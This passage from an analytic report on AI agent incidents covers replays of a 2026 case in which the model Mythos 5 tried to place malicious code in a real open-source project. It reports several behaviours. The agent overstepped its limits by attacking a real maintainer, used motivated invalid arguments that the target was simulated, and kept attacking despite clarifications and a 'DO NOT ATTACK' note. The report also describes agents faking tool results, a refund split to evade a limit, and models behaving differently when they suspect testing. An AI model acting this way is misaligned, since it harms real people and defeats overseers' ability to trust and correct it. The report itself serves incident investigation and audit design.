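Anthropic also tested auto mode, an existing Claude Code feature that checks each proposed action and refuses dangerous ones. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. In a small number of replays that continued after a refusal, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again, while Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real company. Refusal counts alone would not have shown this difference. The replays suggest that auto mode would have worked in two of the three cases.

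Staff could also swap in a different model. At action 67 of the Mythos 5 run, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Claude Opus 5. But in the other incident, at the point where the research model acted against its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. Replaying only one of these incidents would have given a misleading picture of how cautious Opus 5 is.

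### AISI's replays of the attack on a software project

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a summary of the technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues. It covers the July run in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real GitHub project.

Järviniemi and colleagues cut the run when the agent was about to submit its code, had the software summarise everything up to that point, and edited the summary. In every version, they replaced misleading terms, such as "personas" for the people the agent was targeting, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that no machine in the test used the project's software, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people.

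They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and ran 25 replays of up to 50 turns for each. A simulator without internet access produced the tool results. They also asked the model questions using the same edited records, so they could directly compare its answers with its actions.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. If its true rate of continuing were below about 89%, it would continue in all 25 less than 5% of the time.

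Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in only 9 of its 43 original runs. The figures are consistent because the replays began at a point that most runs never reached.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary, headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with instructions to leave the maintainers alone and undo what the agent had done to them. The agent continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays (12%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. They find it concerning that the agent ever continued, but note that such a rule would usually be in the system's or user's instructions, not in a summary.

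The summary also contained the agent's own ranked list of next steps, which included submitting malicious code, so the agent was reading notes that contradicted each other. This makes the 3 attacks somewhat less surprising and may help explain the 25 out of 25. The test is still realistic, because real agents inherit plans from their own summaries.

### How the agent defended its conclusion

In a separate test, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and checked its answers for 15 kinds of argument that they considered invalid. 90% of the answers cited a file called CLAUDE.md in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. The file contains instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which many human programmers use. 21% of the answers mentioned that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although Mythos 5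 had found the project by searching for that theme.

Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, since random mistakes would go in both directions. But they knew the maintainer was real, and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for something they know to be true, so the researchers may have missed invalid arguments for that conclusion. The comparison with other models is more convincing. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than any of them, including less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability can't be the explanation.

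Its answers also got worse as the attack went on. When the researchers went back to the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications and asked about the maintainer after every turn, the agent increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether the agent had found new evidence for this, they had Claude Opus 5 review the tool results without the agent's reasoning. It judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, were neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1. The change therefore seems to have come from the agent's own activity, much like the momentum that Anthropic described.

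Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked from records where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for only three models, all from Anthropic. An investigator who asks just one question could easily misjudge whether a model's answers match its actions.

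### Where the October reports agree and differ

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's report. It examines the main trace in depth, along with the other eight in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the agent's behaviour a severe case of overreach and dishonesty. The two organisations shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent.

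XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that two evaluators each found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often realise they are being tested.

AISI bases its case for caution on a larger experiment with 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

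In September, Anthropic had given its evidence for training. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. This is decent evidence that training can help, because both models came from the same starting point. It doesn't settle the disagreement, because the scores came from simulated tests and the extra training might also have made the model better at recognizing such tests.

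AISI's replays also appear to conflict with Anthropic's September ones. In Anthropic's experiment, a single line about the public internet stopped Mythos 5's original plan every time, while in AISI's, 16 clarifications failed to stop it, including one that described the internet as live and public. The position of the text could explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, before the agent had committed to the attack, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a summary of an attack already under way and then let the agent work for up to 50 turns. Moving AISI's clarifications into the latest message could test this explanation.

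### What can go wrong in a replay

Replays with made-up tool results are hard to interpret because an agent that calls the internet simulated is right. Anthropic ran 150 fresh simulations of an impossible hacking task, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. In all of those runs, it described the whole environment or the people in it as fake. It might have reached that conclusion through the same biased reasoning as in the real incident, or because it noticed flaws in the simulation.

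A model that suspects it is in a simulation with fake targets may attack more readily than it would in real life, while one that suspects researchers are testing its alignment may behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it often suspected a simulation. In 89% of its runs on the 100 simulated challenges, it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

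Harmful steps already in the record can also raise the rate, as Anthropic acknowledges. This matters most when a newer model continues an older model's run, because the newer model starts with a plan it might never have made. Fresh simulations avoid this, but Anthropic's simulator actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. That is one reason Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of its runs there but attempted to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's runs. Another is that Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity.

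Nobody could read all these replays, so both organisations relied on models to classify them. At AISI, Opus 5 ran the simulations, classified the results and was also one of the models being tested. Anthropic's staff read the responses that their graders flagged, but couldn't check every judgment. They trust comparisons between versions of a record more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict about both versions. Absolute rates also depend on what is measured. For action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside the test system in about 45% of replays by one measure and went ahead with its plan in about 77% by another.

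Finally, a replay requires the model that produced the trace, and developers change and retire their models. Only Anthropic can replay the run of its internal research model, and it has not yet replayed the incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has released the full Mythos 5 trace for others to study, but each of these traces triggered the safeguards on several of its released models within the first 7,000 tokens. An outsider who tried to replay the run with those safeguards on would probably be blocked.

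## Reviews of practice and law: is the trace complete, unaltered and available?

An investigator can read or replay a trace only if somebody stored it and will share it, and can rely on it only if nobody has altered it. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept most of the traces they needed from their own tests. For agents used by ordinary companies, what an investigator can get depends on what the company chose to record, what the law requires it to keep, and who is asking.

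### What companies record

Public documents about agents usually mention some kind of trace. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 such documents and found that 37 clearly described a trace, 23 partly described one, and three were unclear. They counted a trace only if the document described a history of steps or events, so a demonstration of an agent's final result didn't qualify.

Shi and DiFranzo picked documents that described some machinery between the agent and the outside world in enough detail to classify at least two of its functions, so writing about agents in general probably describes traces less often. The pattern also appears outside research papers. Of the 46 papers, 28 (61%) clearly described traces, as did 9 of the 17 other documents (53%).

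Far fewer documents covered what an investigator needs to judge an action. Only 17 clearly set out what the agent had authority to do. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can record a message without showing which request authorised the recipient, or a booking without showing whether the traveller saw the final price first. Developers can fix most bugs without these details.

Companies also delete traces. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. When OpenAI received its alert on 19 July, the earliest known file on the agents' message board was already 90 days old, so a company with a 30-day limit would have deleted the traces from that time.

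Some guidance accepts that certain agents will leave almost no trace. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, sets out four tiers.

| Tier | Suggested for | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work that a person checks, such as software that goes through code review | Basic security events, and a written justification for keeping so little |
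| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Inputs, times, tool calls and outcomes |
| 2 | Regulated work and decisions that affect customers | The above, plus reasoning that the model writes before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | The above, plus the full context, in a tamper-evident form |

Tier 0 makes sense where a leak would do more damage than a missing log. But code review is a doubtful substitute for a trace, because the reviewer sees the finished code and not the commands the agent ran. As Shi and DiFranzo note, review comes too late if one of those commands has already exposed a password or contacted an outside service.

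A company that wants to keep everything may be unable to, because some developers hide their models' reasoning text from customers. FINOS says that a company using such a model can't fully reach tier 3. Even the reasoning that a customer can get may leave out what drove the action, as the hint experiments showed.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

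### How a hash chain exposes later edits

A company that keeps its own log can rewrite it. Software can make such changes detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find a second text with a given fingerprint.

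Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2 and h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3 and h₂).

The table shows three entries from run-7731, an invented example in which an agent split a refund to get around a $200 limit. The fingerprints are also invented and have only four characters, while real ones often have 64.

| Entry | Fingerprint of the entry before | Content | Fingerprint of this entry |
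|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $380 refund refused: no supervisor approval | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7c1e | $190 refund paid | b250 |
| 3 | b250 | $190 refund paid | 09fd |

Suppose somebody at the shop later changes entry 1 to show that a supervisor approved the refund. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes, say, e83a. Entry 2 still contains the old fingerprint, 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will notice the mismatch.

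A more careful forger would also put e83a into entry 2. That changes entry 2's fingerprint, so the forger has to update entry 3 too, and its fingerprint becomes 5d77. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody could detect the forgery from the log alone.

If the shop had sent the fingerprint 09fd to its auditor on the day of the run, the auditor could compare it with 5d77 and see that somebody had changed the log. This one fingerprint would reveal a change to any of the three entries, because each fingerprint depends on everything before it. The auditor can hold it without seeing any customer's data. But it can't reveal changes to entries added after the shop sent it.

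### What a tamper-evident log costs

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built a system of this kind for agents. For every action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a human approved, what ran, what changed, what the agent had read, which code versions were in use, and who delegated the task.

The recorder deliberately leaves out the reasoning text. The researchers explain that the text differs in form between models, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that a developer's contract may forbid customers to log it. Pustozerova and colleagues want it saved because it can help to identify attacks on the reasoning process. An investigator with only the recorder's output would have good evidence of what an agent did, but not the agent's own account of why.

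After every 100 events, the recorder combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a company prove that an event belongs to the batch by disclosing that event's record and about seven fingerprints, without revealing the other 99 events. The recorder then computes a fingerprint that covers this batch and all earlier ones, and publishes it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

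Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and counted how often their checks noticed.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
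| Write a second, consistent version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. The bottom row matters most when the company itself is under suspicion, because the company controls the log and can rebuild the whole chain. These percentages confirm that the design works as the mathematics predicts, but they don't measure how well it would resist a skilled attacker who looks for faults in the software or steals its keys.

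The recorder adds little time or storage. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. (The paper's measurements show that the 48 microseconds is the total time, although its summary describes it as added time.) Over 100,000 events, the recorder adds 24 megabytes and less than three seconds. Most of these events were synthetic. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the recorder added about 14 microseconds each.

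Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. Publishing more often leaves less of the log unprotected but costs more. If an agent takes one action per second, batches of 10 leave a gap of 10 seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network, while batches of 1,000 leave a gap of about 17 minutes and cost 23 cents.

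Many companies won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, and that an independent timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that both trust it. A blockchain helps when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared these options in theory but did not test them against each other.

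### A faithful copy of a false record

A hash chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the log was complete. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that controlled the machines where their commands ran got false tool results into their traces. A hash chain would have preserved those results, and an investigator who saw an intact chain might have trusted them more.

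Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their design. If an agent acts through a channel that bypasses the recorder, the log omits the action and every check still passes. If an attacker takes over the machine, nobody can trust the recorder's later entries. To make the recorder harder to bypass, they suggest running it on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they haven't built this.

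Another precaution is to let something other than the agent write the log. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format that permits agents to record their own actions only at the lowest levels of trust. At higher levels, a separate component, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through, should write and sign the entries. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. This addresses concerns about the agent, but may not address concerns about the company that runs it, which often runs the gateway too.

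Emirdag (2026) addresses this second worry by proposing that an independent party keep the evidence of what an agent did, because operators can alter the logs they hold. Independent custody doesn't help with an action that nobody recorded. For that, an investigator needs a record made separately, such as the payment processor's ledger in run-7731.

Sharif also distinguishes entries by when the software writes them. An entry written after an action can show what happened, but it can't prove that anyone checked the action first. For high-risk systems, the format therefore requires an entry with the authorisation decision before any payment, message or database change, and a second entry with the result should follow. The software itself labels each entry as written "before" or "after", so a dishonest operator could mislabel it. A timestamp from an outside service, which the format allows but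 doesn't require, would make this harder.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the most directly relevant legal duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, as in hiring or biometric identification, or because it is part of a regulated product. The hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined would probably be high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't. The table uses the Act's term "provider" for the company that puts a system on the market.

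| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

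The first two duties were due in August 2026 for high-risk uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026).

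Many systems will be exempt from the logging duties even after those dates. The duties apply to a system already on the market only once the provider significantly changes its design. A company could start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers update agents often, so whether the duties apply may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

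It is unclear which systems the duty to report incidents covers before December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues give its starting date as August 2026, but the postponed parts of the Act include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. If an attacker takes over a company's agent, the company has to report this under Article 73 only if it leads to a type of harm that the Act lists. EchoLeak, the flaw through which an email could extract data from Microsoft's assistant, would not have to be reported on its own.

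Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the 2026 amendments don't change its date. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues discuss, providers would report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and include an analysis of the root cause. The draft didn't specify how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

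The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. FINOS lists the purposes Article 12 gives for logging: to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to help the provider follow the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, writes to memory or delegation between agents. It also doesn't require cryptographic protection. In FINOS's view, logs that only the operator can vouch for "satisfy the form of Article 12 record-keeping but weaken its purpose".

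Keeping logs for six months may not be enough either. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in September, a company that keeps its logs for exactly six months will have deleted the January entry in July. Pustozerova and colleagues expect that some companies will log more than the law requires, for security and in their own interest.

### Draft standards for agent logs

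Since the Act doesn't specify a format, several people have proposed one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires after six months unless someone renews it. The IETF's page for the first version of Agent Audit Trail lists Sharif's proposal as an individual draft with no recorded consensus. Another IETF draft, from May 2026, describes how to link a user's intent, the delegation of a task, the authorisation and the action across several systems. An IETF (2026) draft from February, which expired in August, addresses whether an agent's record faithfully represents its behaviour.

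These drafts describe how to keep a log, but none requires a company to keep one. A file format also cannot guarantee that an agent's stated reasons are its real ones, because the software that writes the log has no way to check.

Sharif's draft also shows that a log can be tamper-evident but nearly unreadable. To protect privacy, the draft forbids storing raw inputs, outputs, tool arguments and reasoning text in the log and allows only their fingerprints. Recording the language model's identity is optional. A company that wants to keep the originals has to store them in a separate system and link them to the log.

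In this format, the trace of run-7731 would show one refused call to the refund tool and then two successful ones. The arguments of the two successful calls would have identical fingerprints, because both were for $190 on the same order. An investigator could tell that the agent had made the same payment twice, but not how much it paid.

An investigator who knew the order number and the exact layout of the arguments could find the amount by calculating the fingerprint for $1, $2, $3 and so on until one matched. This would take 190 attempts and a tiny fraction of a second. The method would help the investigation, but a nosy employee could use it too. Fingerprints are therefore a poor way to hide short, predictable facts, though they work well for long or unpredictable text. Sharif's draft partly recognises this by telling companies to treat fingerprints of personal data as personal data when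 someone asks for erasure.

The draft recommends keeping logs of high-risk systems for twelve months, double the legal minimum. It isn't a reliable guide to the law, because the version of 19 August 2026 still gives that month as the start of the logging duty, even though the postponement had taken effect three weeks earlier.

### The privacy cost of full traces

An agent's complete trace may contain passwords, private messages and details about people who never used the agent. It also records how employees work. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can increase surveillance and change how an organisation works. Only 9 of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. Even without a leak, a manager authorised to read a trace can use it to discipline someone for something unrelated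 to the incident.

One reply is to limit what companies keep, and for how long, according to the purpose. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a short default period and extending it if an investigation begins. Companies would keep logs longer from the start where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent makes financial decisions or can access a user's accounts. Shi and DiFranzo would preserve the relevant records as soon as a dispute begins. These rules are sensible but work only if somebody notices the problem before the default period ends.

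Companies can also limit which events each person can read. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. However, the software derives these keys from a single batch key, and if a court orders the company to hand that key over, the recipient can read every event in the batch.

Redaction is hard because the private part of a trace may also be the cause of the incident. In EchoLeak, the email that an investigator most needed to read was in someone's inbox. Ezell and colleagues therefore want the incident report to include a redacted log, with a more complete one available to investigators who ask.

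Pustozerova and colleagues prefer fixed categories to free text in published reports. They want each category to be broad enough to contain many incidents, because readers can work out which company an entry is about if its category is too narrow. Readers learn little, however, from categories that are too broad. They also warn that an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor to force confidential details into a report.

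Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views of one record. These would reduce the number of people who see the full trace but not the amount of data the company stores, so they work best alongside limits on retention.

Deletion is a problem for hash chains because removing an entry looks like tampering. Sharif's solution is to replace the entry with a note that records when and why it was deleted and keeps the original fingerprint, so that the chain still connects. A company could misuse this by erasing an awkward entry and citing privacy. The note would show that an entry had been deleted, but not whether the stated reason was genuine.

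### Who can get the trace

Access to the trace is simplest when one organisation develops the agent, operates it and suffers the damage, as AISI nearly did with its own test. Often these are different parties. For example, a travel agency might run an agent built on another company's model, and the agent might cancel the flight of a passenger who has never heard of it.

| Party | What it probably has | What it probably lacks |
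|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning text it hides from customers | What happened at the airline; everything, if it agreed to store nothing |
| Travel agency | Instructions, tool calls and approvals | Hidden reasoning text and records of the model's training |
| Airline | The cancellation and the account that requested it | Who instructed the agent, and why it cancelled |
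| Passenger | A cancellation email | Everything else |

The passenger has the strongest reason to ask for an explanation but the least information. The travel agency can investigate what the agent did, but may need the developer's help to find out why. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when it could reconstruct an attack from its own side but could not learn whose agents were responsible.

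Better records would make these pieces easier to join. When one agent passes a task to another, Agent Flight Recorder copies the request's fingerprint from the first agent's log into the second agent's log. An investigator with both logs can then prove which agent sent the request to which. But a published fingerprint doesn't oblige anyone to hand over the log. If a company refuses, or has lost the data, the fingerprint proves only that a record once existed.

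A regulator can sometimes compel disclosure. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authority supervising an AI system for information and documents that the Act requires. That authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The passenger doesn't have this right, and it wouldn't help much if the agent isn't high-risk, because the Act then wouldn't require anyone to keep its logs.

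Supervision is split much as the evidence is. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office also supervises agents made by the same company or group as the model. A national authority would normally supervise the travel agency's agent, while the Commission would supervise the model it runs on. The two authorities would have to cooperate to see the whole trace.

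Outsiders without the legal power to compel access depend on the company's consent. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access programmes in advance, including on-site visits, so that investigators can examine sensitive records and rerun the same version of the model. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues roughly this kind of access, but set the terms itself.

Everyone else has to use public incident databases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles and contain no activity logs, according to Ezell and colleagues. They add that developers have little incentive to share unflattering findings. Pustozerova and colleagues see a possible model in European aviation, where the law requires staff and companies to report certain safety events. The law also requires authorities to remove identifying details and protects people who report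 from punishment for honest mistakes.
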